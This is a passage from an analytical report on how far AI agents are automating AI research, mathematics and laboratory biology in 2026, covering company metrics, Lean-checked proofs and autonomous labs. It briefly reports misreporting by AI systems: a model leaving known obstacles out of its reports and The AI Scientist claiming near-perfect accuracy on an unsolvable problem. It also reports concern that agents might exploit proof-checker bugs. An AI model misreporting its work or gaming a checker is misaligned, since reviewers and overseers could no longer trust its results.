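By October, agents were completing four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than they had completed tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could do at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Avoiding the agents' weak points would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved, while delegating harder tasks would make the rate understate their improvement. For the September report, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded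 tasks with uncertain outcomes.

A success rate of 46 per cent is of limited use to a researcher who cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, therefore looks at the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. One reason for the gap is that benchmark tasks need clear right answers, which everyday research often lacks. Another is that METR measures a task's length by how long generally skilled people take to do it. An expert in the particular field may be much faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company.

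Naam argues against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but he adjusted OpenAI's figure in the agents' favour, raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' software tools. The gap does not by itself undermine Tadepalli's calculation, which depends on the horizon's growth rate, not its length. By his formula, the capability return would stay above 1 unless the doubling time rose from 131 days to about 450. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts, but four months of data from one company are not enough to settle the matter.

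#### Who has the ideas

Planning made up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026. When OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come from, those who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

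This is still tool-aided research, but Codex now does more than carry out instructions. Some OpenAI researchers complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to check before scaling it up. One pretraining researcher believes they are still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but has no confidence that this will last.

OpenAI also tests how well its models can improve AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. In the tests, a model must find out why an experiment failed, write faster code for a chip, or train a small language model in less time. These tasks are more like research than school exams are, but someone else has already chosen each problem and decided what counts as a solution.

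### Anthropic's index and an outside check

To measure automation, Anthropic instead divided its AI research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far its Claude models had automated each one. By this index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Even when leading, Claude works under human supervision. Tadepalli could not use the index in his own estimates because Anthropic published only the totals, not the tasks or their ratings. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

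The share of work an AI does is not the same as the resulting gain in speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly, the whole would go about a third faster by Amdahl's law, provided nobody used the freed time on other tasks. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

Newer evidence comes closer to a doubling. Naam reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the speed to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is a large effect but still less than double.

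METR is independent of Anthropic, but readers cannot fully check its conclusion. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that much of the speed-up came from faster growth in spending and other inputs but does not settle how much AI contributed. Higher spending and AI overlap as explanations, since some of the extra money presumably went on running AI agents.

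Mowshowitz and Naam also suggest that Anthropic may have improved faster than the field as a whole because it was catching up. It used to trail OpenAI on a widely used index of AI capability, and by November the two companies' best models were about level. A company that is behind can improve faster partly because others have already shown what works. METR's figure for one company is therefore weak evidence of how fast the whole field is improving.

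### Tests of whole projects

Company data mostly cover single tasks that a researcher has already separated from a larger project, so they are weak evidence on whether an agent could carry out a whole project.

A 2026 paper in *Nature* describes Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, the best-known attempt to automate AI research. In the main test, Sakana submitted three papers written by a later version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication. The system can therefore produce a paper that reviewers find acceptable, but workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and one success in three is weak evidence of how often the system's findings are true or useful.

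Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The original authors judged the resulting papers and rejected both. A repeat of one project with a model from OpenAI had much the same result.

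Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have come out since. But the judges had worked on the same questions themselves, so they were better placed than most reviewers to notice if an agent had missed the point. The result also fits the complaints of OpenAI's researchers, whose agents can write and run an experiment's code but are much less reliable at deciding which experiment matters.

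The results of ScientistTwo, another system for carrying out research projects, are harder to interpret because its evaluation relies partly on AI reviewers. AI reviewers are cheap enough to grade thousands of papers, but if they were trained on text similar to the writing system's, they may give high scores to its style, and those scores would then show little about the research. Evaluators can test for this by having human experts grade a random sample of the same papers without seeing the AI's scores.

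A reviewer who sees only the finished paper depends on it to describe the work honestly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting can be serious, as in the noisy-data test of The AI Scientist, where the agent reported near-perfect accuracy on a problem that had no perfect solution. Reviewers would need the agent's logs and code as well as its paper.

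### Why more activity has brought little extra progress so far

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for about half an eight-hour workday per researcher per day. By October, they ran for 5.7 workdays, 11 times as much. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day, and the heaviest users' agents cost about $23,000.

Model quality has risen far more slowly than that. The best available measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. Epoch's estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The periods and versions of the index differ, but even if the two rates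 were comparable, OpenAI's would be only about 17 per cent higher.

Other evidence suggests that the agents are useful despite the low figure. In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The agents had eased one bottleneck, but the researchers still had others.

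In September, OpenAI predicted that overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with its measures of activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks, including computing power. Researchers were running a record number of experiments each, but the company had also acquired many more chips, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) similarly notes that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August, but that nobody has shown this produced 3.1 times the science.

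Running time is a poor measure of research because it includes the time agents spend on failed attempts, and agents working in parallel may try the same thing. Much of the increase in running time has probably gone into work that was not worth people's time, such as watching every training run around the clock. This work is useful, but less so than the tasks people already chose to do themselves.

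The key quantity is the elasticity of progress, the percentage by which progress speeds up when agents do 1 per cent more work. Cunningham and colleagues focus on measuring such elasticities in a September 2026 paper on automating AI research. Tadepalli says that they, like him, distinguish the range of tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them, but that they need fewer assumptions than he does about how research tasks fit together. A small elasticity would explain OpenAI's figures. If it were 0.1, for example, 11 times as much agent work would speed up progress by only about 27 per cent.

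The elasticity could rise as agents take on more kinds of work. When agents can do only a few tasks, extra running time soon stops helping. Once they can also design environments and write the code that runs finished models, the same extra time would relieve more bottlenecks. OpenAI's index also lags behind the research. A model released in November reflects months of earlier research, so most of what the agents did in October can affect only later models.

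## AI systems doing mathematics: results that can be checked by machine

Mathematics avoids two bottlenecks that slow AI research. Proving a theorem takes no experiments, and a computer can check the proof without relying on anyone's judgement. An AI system could therefore take a problem from question to checked result without a laboratory or a referee. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their staff announced solutions to two of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

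### How a language model works with a proof checker

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write theorem statements and their proofs as code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean has two layers. A large outer program translates this code, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A small inner program, the kernel, needs no knowledge of the subject because it only checks that each translated step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

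Language models can suggest many ways to prove something, but some of their arguments look right and are wrong. Lean makes up for this serious weakness. A model that writes its argument in Lean can find where the check fails and try again, thousands of times if necessary, without human supervision. Its mistakes waste computing time but do not end up in the finished proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's kernel is an older and strictly literal kind of software. Using it is therefore different from asking one language model to check another's work.

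Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon, who resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. ChatGPT wrote their Lean proof.

Before such tools, referees struggled to check very long proofs. Twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and said only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Thomas Hales, one of the proof's creators, then organised a formal check by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

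### What a formal check leaves open

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Is the formal statement the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Comparing the formal statement with the intended one usually takes a human expert. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right:

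∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In Lean, however, ℕ includes zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. People would soon notice this error, because nobody could prove the false statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a definition required something impossible, the theorem would be true only because it applied to nothing, and its proof would pass every check.

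Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains only definitions that human experts have checked. It lacks some that the Hodge conjecture needs, so one formal version of the conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

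Larger libraries will make such statements shorter. Axiom's agents have translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work in algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. But people who use an AI-written library still depend on its definitions.

Bugs in Lean's kernel became a more pressing concern in 2026. AI agents are very good at finding them, as de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* after two such episodes in August. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless developed con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent (Breitner,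 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under his supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The software that runs con-leche could still contain a bug, so Breitner also made a version in another programming language.

A proof can pass a formal check without being important or understood by anyone. By November, dozens of Claude agents had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the proof runs to 13 million lines and includes 30,300 intermediate theorems. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians had accepted a proof since the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was translating known mathematics into Lean.

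### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Five weeks later it announced a solution to a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

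Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The problem is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

OpenAI's agents constructed a flow that breaks down. A smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex, which shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D of the official problem, which allow an outside force. This fluid would stay at rest without the force, so the example does not settle whether a flow can break down on its own.

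About 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, the version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to put the result into Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The 10,000 agents' combined running time was about a century. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* repeats *The Guardian*'s figure of $15 million, 15 times the prize, which OpenAI says it will not claim.

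OpenAI credits the proof to its AI system, but people chose the problem, and they had a hint. The company started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that researchers connected with its rival Anthropic had solved major problems. The rumours probably referred to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, who were using AI to study closely related equations. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's system used the same broad approach as theirs, on which "almost nobody" else was working. He was involved in the dispute that followed, so his account needs some caution. Even a vague rumour of success is useful to a company, because it helps the company decide which problem is worth millions of dollars of computing.

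No independent group had verified the result when OpenAI announced it on 8 September. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute's rules also require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so no solution from 2026 can win a prize before 2028. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a solution that Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

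### The 722 papers of October

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code, but the code did not always cover the main theorem. Writing on 12 November, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary, which Buzzard still considers impressive. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

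On these figures, the code states the main theorem in about 250 cases, roughly a third of the total. Even many of those had not yet been systematically checked against Buzzard's four questions, although he had no reason to expect any of them to fail. Because of a sign error, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code. This is a tiny share, but it reflects only the errors found within about a month.

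If a specialist needed one month to check each of the roughly 430 papers without Lean code by hand, checking them all would take about 36 years of one person's time. Lean does not show which of these papers are worth checking.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to a very precise estimate of how many primes there are up to x:

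π(x) = Li(x) + O(√x · log x)

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) is a smooth function that approximates it. The last term means that the error grows no faster than a constant multiple of √x · log x.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had found a proof after about six weeks of work. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. He released it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics well enough to write it up properly.

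#### Who found the proof

Alpöge started from a method that the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The method bounds the number N of points that satisfy some condition. One builds a polynomial of degree D that has a zero repeated M times at each of those points, where a double root counts as two zeros. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so N·M ≤ D, which gives N ≤ D/M. A large M gives a tight bound. The method is hard to apply to whole numbers because counting repeated zeros relies on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

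Alpöge had found a way around this in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for primes. Claude then proposed using a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry functions from one highly symmetric setting to another, to get the effect of many repeated zeros. For primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge describes this as one of dozens of such contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

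By this account, the project started as tool-aided research and became much more autonomous. A person chose the problem and the general approach, but Claude developed parts of the argument that he could not yet explain. He was far from a typical user, since he had planned to work on this problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

Lean can confirm the proof, but the account of how it was produced rests on Alpöge's word and a timeline that Claude compiled for him. He works for Anthropic, and the announcement came a day after the company's stock market debut, although he says the timing was not a publicity stunt. Such accounts would be easier to check if mathematicians adopted a practice that Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, has tried. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, he labelled every paragraph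 of a paper as human or AI writing and linked to the prompts and transcripts. This is laborious and does not settle how much credit belongs to the person who wrote the prompt.

#### How others checked it

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day. Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in full, goes through Buzzard's four questions:

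| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the intended one? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
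| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | The official kernel, con-leche and several checkers in other programming languages accepted the exported proof |

The evidence on the statement is unusually strong because mathematicians wrote the statement before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the statement to Mathlib.

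Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check that also covered the broader version for a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels found no errors. Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance that something is wrong at about zero.

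Another attempt on the problem, a 940-page manuscript by the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo, shows how much difference this makes. Masullo released it in November after nearly 12 years of work without AI, and he says it is incomplete and has problems. Specialists could need months to decide whether its ideas can be saved, whereas they confirmed a far longer proof in a day.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

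### Successes without a count of failures

Companies announce the problems their systems solve, so a list of successes can make AI look more capable than it is. OpenAI's September figures cover some of the work that such a list leaves out. Its agents generated about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) on several Millennium problems and other hard questions. About 130 billion of those tokens went to Navier–Stokes, and the rest went to other problems, including the Euler equations. The company announced a solution to only one Millennium problem. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of problems fixed in advance, the same budget for each, and a count of the failures.

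The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection, because nobody can say that Anthropic picked an obscure problem that happened to suit its model. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out that people had for decades named the hypothesis as the problem whose solution would signal very powerful AI. He adds that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035. But the proof is a single success by a specialist with access to an unreleased system, and it does not show how often others would succeed.

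Yudkowsky also thinks the methods should carry over to anything that can be tested conclusively, including improvements to AI itself. That is plausible for faster code, which a computer can test in seconds, but less plausible for AI research that depends on training runs, because their results may be ambiguous.

### Who reads the proofs

A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming some version of the Riemann hypothesis, and those that Alpöge's proof covers no longer need that assumption. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects much more from a proof that people understand. He told *Scientific American* that it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, said he was "super excited" by the solution but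 found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

Efforts to understand the proof began at once, and AI did much of the work. Within two days, Rubinstein had used three companies' AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in classical language. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not yet prove them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length, and the shorter version passed the same kinds of check. Sernau's edition for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one, because a compact machine-checked proof can be very hard for a person to follow.

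On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note on the central idea. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that she drew on both Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide. If AI can keep shortening and explaining its own proofs this quickly, the shortage of understanding may be temporary for famous theorems, but it could last much longer for the hundreds of October papers, which compete for the same few specialists.

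Human mathematicians can absorb new results quickly when they can read them. In August, Alpöge and R. Furman posted a preprint showing that more than two thirds of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta-function lie on Riemann's line and are "simple", meaning that they do not repeat. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of this by another mathematician in September and a slightly better bound of 67.35 per cent by a third in October.

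This kind of exchange depends on openness, which the Navier–Stokes race has put at risk. Buckmaster contacted OpenAI on 3 September to explain what the rumours probably referred to. Three days later he learned that the company had used the same approach to go further. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that if everyone behaved this way, mathematicians would have to keep early results secret, because anyone with enough computing power could finish the work first. OpenAI replies that it proposed a joint announcement and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler problem they had solved, but Buckmaster says its offer excluded Alpöge as a co-author. Priority on one problem is also only a partial remedy if mathematicians can lose the larger problem by sharing a hint.

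As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove matters more. Alpöge praises the taste of the people who chose OpenAI's problems, and his own choices were partly influenced by reading the results. He concluded from one of OpenAI's earlier proofs that Navier–Stokes would soon be solved. He recognised in another Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, which he and Claude later supplied for the Riemann hypothesis.

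## AI systems in the laboratory sciences: how far experiments limit the pace

An AI system can test thousands of attempted mathematical proofs in a day, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test is also expensive and often settles only part of the question. People who agree on these limits still disagree widely about how much AI could speed up biology. The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

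### The compressed century

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly ten times the usual speed. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). The 5 to 10 years start only when "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Slow progress with weaker systems therefore does not refute his prediction, though it can show which obstacles powerful AI would face.

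Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that analyses data, plans experiments, directs the robots or people who carry them out, and invents new methods. He also observes that a tiny number of researchers make many of the major discoveries, often more than one each. He infers that discovery depends more on skill than on luck, so a large supply of skill should produce many more discoveries. But successful researchers may also attract more money and better equipment, which AI would not automatically supply.

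In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too complex to predict, human institutions move slowly, and physical laws rule some things out. He says he could imagine 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but is very sceptical about 100 years in one. On this view, slow experiments set a minimum time for progress more than they limit how much progress is possible.

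Amodei has since said more about when powerful AI might arrive than about the tenfold figure. In a later essay, which skybrian-links' *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology* quotes, he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off. In September 2026 he told the United Nations Security Council that he expected "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). That statement is much harder to test than the original forecast because it has no number or date.

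### Robots that choose their own experiments

Ross King's group, which built the robot scientists Adam and Eve, has connected language models to a robot laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system studies baker's yeast. The system starts with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast genes, chemistry and growth. One program searches these facts for logical rules, and a statistical model connects the rules to measurements of amino acids in yeast strains that each lack a gene. For example, strains that tolerate lithium poorly tend to contain less arginine, so adding arginine might help yeast survive lithium.

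This produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. Agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then designed the tests. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) explains that one agent drafted plans, another chose the best one, and a third translated it into instructions for the equipment. Robots mixed the liquids, grew the yeast for about 20 hours and took samples, with ten separate cultures for each condition. People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, transferred files and reviewed the safety of the experiments.

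The system tested nine hypotheses, fewer than one for every 200 it had generated. In three cases, the amino acid or related compound had the predicted effect on the yeast's resistance and a control substance did not explain it:

- Arginine made caffeine more harmful.
- Glutamate made a compound called spermine more harmful.
- Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid.

In a fourth case, lysine clearly protected yeast from a strong sugar solution, although the system had predicted harm. The other five tests showed no effect specific to the substance.

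The aminoadipate result is the best evidence that the loop works, because the system formed that hypothesis from the data of an earlier test that failed. The effects are better established than the explanations for them. Of the three successful predictions, only the one about arginine was also right about the substance building up inside the cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that glutamate acts through something the cell makes from it.

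The Chalmers laboratory therefore belongs at level 3 of King's scale of autonomy, where a system runs the experimental loop on a question that people have set. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King predicts that autonomous laboratories will study biology much faster than people can today. The yeast results show that the loop works, but they don't measure the predicted speed-up. A faster language model would not shorten the 20 hours of growth.

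The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes and tests new materials, runs experiments an estimated 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). Its robots mix and bake powders, scan the products with X-rays and use each result to choose the next experiment. People still set the direction of the research, and when a rack jams at night, a graduate student may have to log in remotely to fix it.

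In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials in days. The journal later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The robots had made samples quickly, but identifying them took longer, which a count of experiments per day would not show.

### When AI proposes and people test

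Most AI systems in biology leave the physical work to people. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that propose hypotheses, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the non-profit FutureHouse. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers used Co-Scientist to identify vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, as a possible treatment for liver fibrosis. The researchers tested it on liver organoids, small pieces of lab-grown tissue. A protein involved in scarring had changed how DNA was packaged, and the drug reduced those changes by 91 per cent.

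This result makes vorinostat worth studying further, but it gives little indication of how much the drug would help a patient. Doctors already know something about its safety from using it to treat cancer, which might save time. Trials would still have to show that it works against fibrosis at a dose fibrosis patients can tolerate.

Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman writes that both systems did in hours the reading, refining of hypotheses and interpretation of data that would take a team weeks or months. A reader commented on his essay that the laboratory replaced the cells and test material Robin had proposed with others that were easier to obtain and quicker to use. Laboratory capacity can therefore affect which version of an idea people test, as well as when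 they test it.

FutureHouse's more recent system, Kosmos, is said to do six months of research in a day. That figure comes from early users' estimates of how long the work would have taken them, so it measures how much labour they thought they saved, not how many discoveries were confirmed. Faster reading and analysis would also not shorten an experiment that takes six months to run.

#### The disputed enzyme system

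Anthropic's biology laboratory announced its first discovery on 23 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

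Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months for this search. Its scientists gave the initial instructions and carried out all the lab experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow. The company named the biological system ART but does not know what it does. Amodei called the finding "preliminary" and suggested that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results do not demonstrate gene editing or explain how the system works (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

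Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing its results. They had regularly used Claude for code and manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research on the enzyme and claims to have discovered only the repeats and what they suggest.

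If both accounts are true, Mestre's team found the pattern first and Claude found it independently. That would still be an achievement for the agents, though not a new discovery. But comparing 21 hours with four years does not measure the speed-up, because Mestre's team spent those years on more than the search. After the search, anyone who wants to use ART for gene therapy must still find out what it does, make it work in human cells and test it for safety.

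### What scientists do with the hours they save

Scientists already face this problem on a smaller scale. In the September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI saves them almost seven hours a week. Their other answers help explain why they don't simply turn those hours into discoveries. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

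Scientists also spend part of the time AI saves them checking its work, and 46 per cent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it this way. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu explains that the effort required depends on the field. A computer scientist can review code at a desk, but a biologist may have to test a prediction in a wet laboratory, where people work with cells and chemicals. In that case, checking the prediction means running the experiment that holds up the project.

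The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. It also relied on their own accounts of how their bottlenecks had changed. Even so, the answers varied between fields in a plausible way. Almost a quarter of all the scientists said their main constraint was experiments or data collection, compared with closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

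AI might ease the shortage of experiments by advising people at the bench. A randomized trial tested this kind of help with 153 novices in a wet laboratory. Access to mid-2025 language models made no significant difference to the primary outcome, the trial's main measure of success. The result does not exclude a modest benefit, and newer models might do better. It is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who already know the basic techniques and may need advice on harder problems. But it does show that a model's knowledge of biology does not automatically give a beginner the skill to carry out an experiment.

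#### Five years of almost free protein structures

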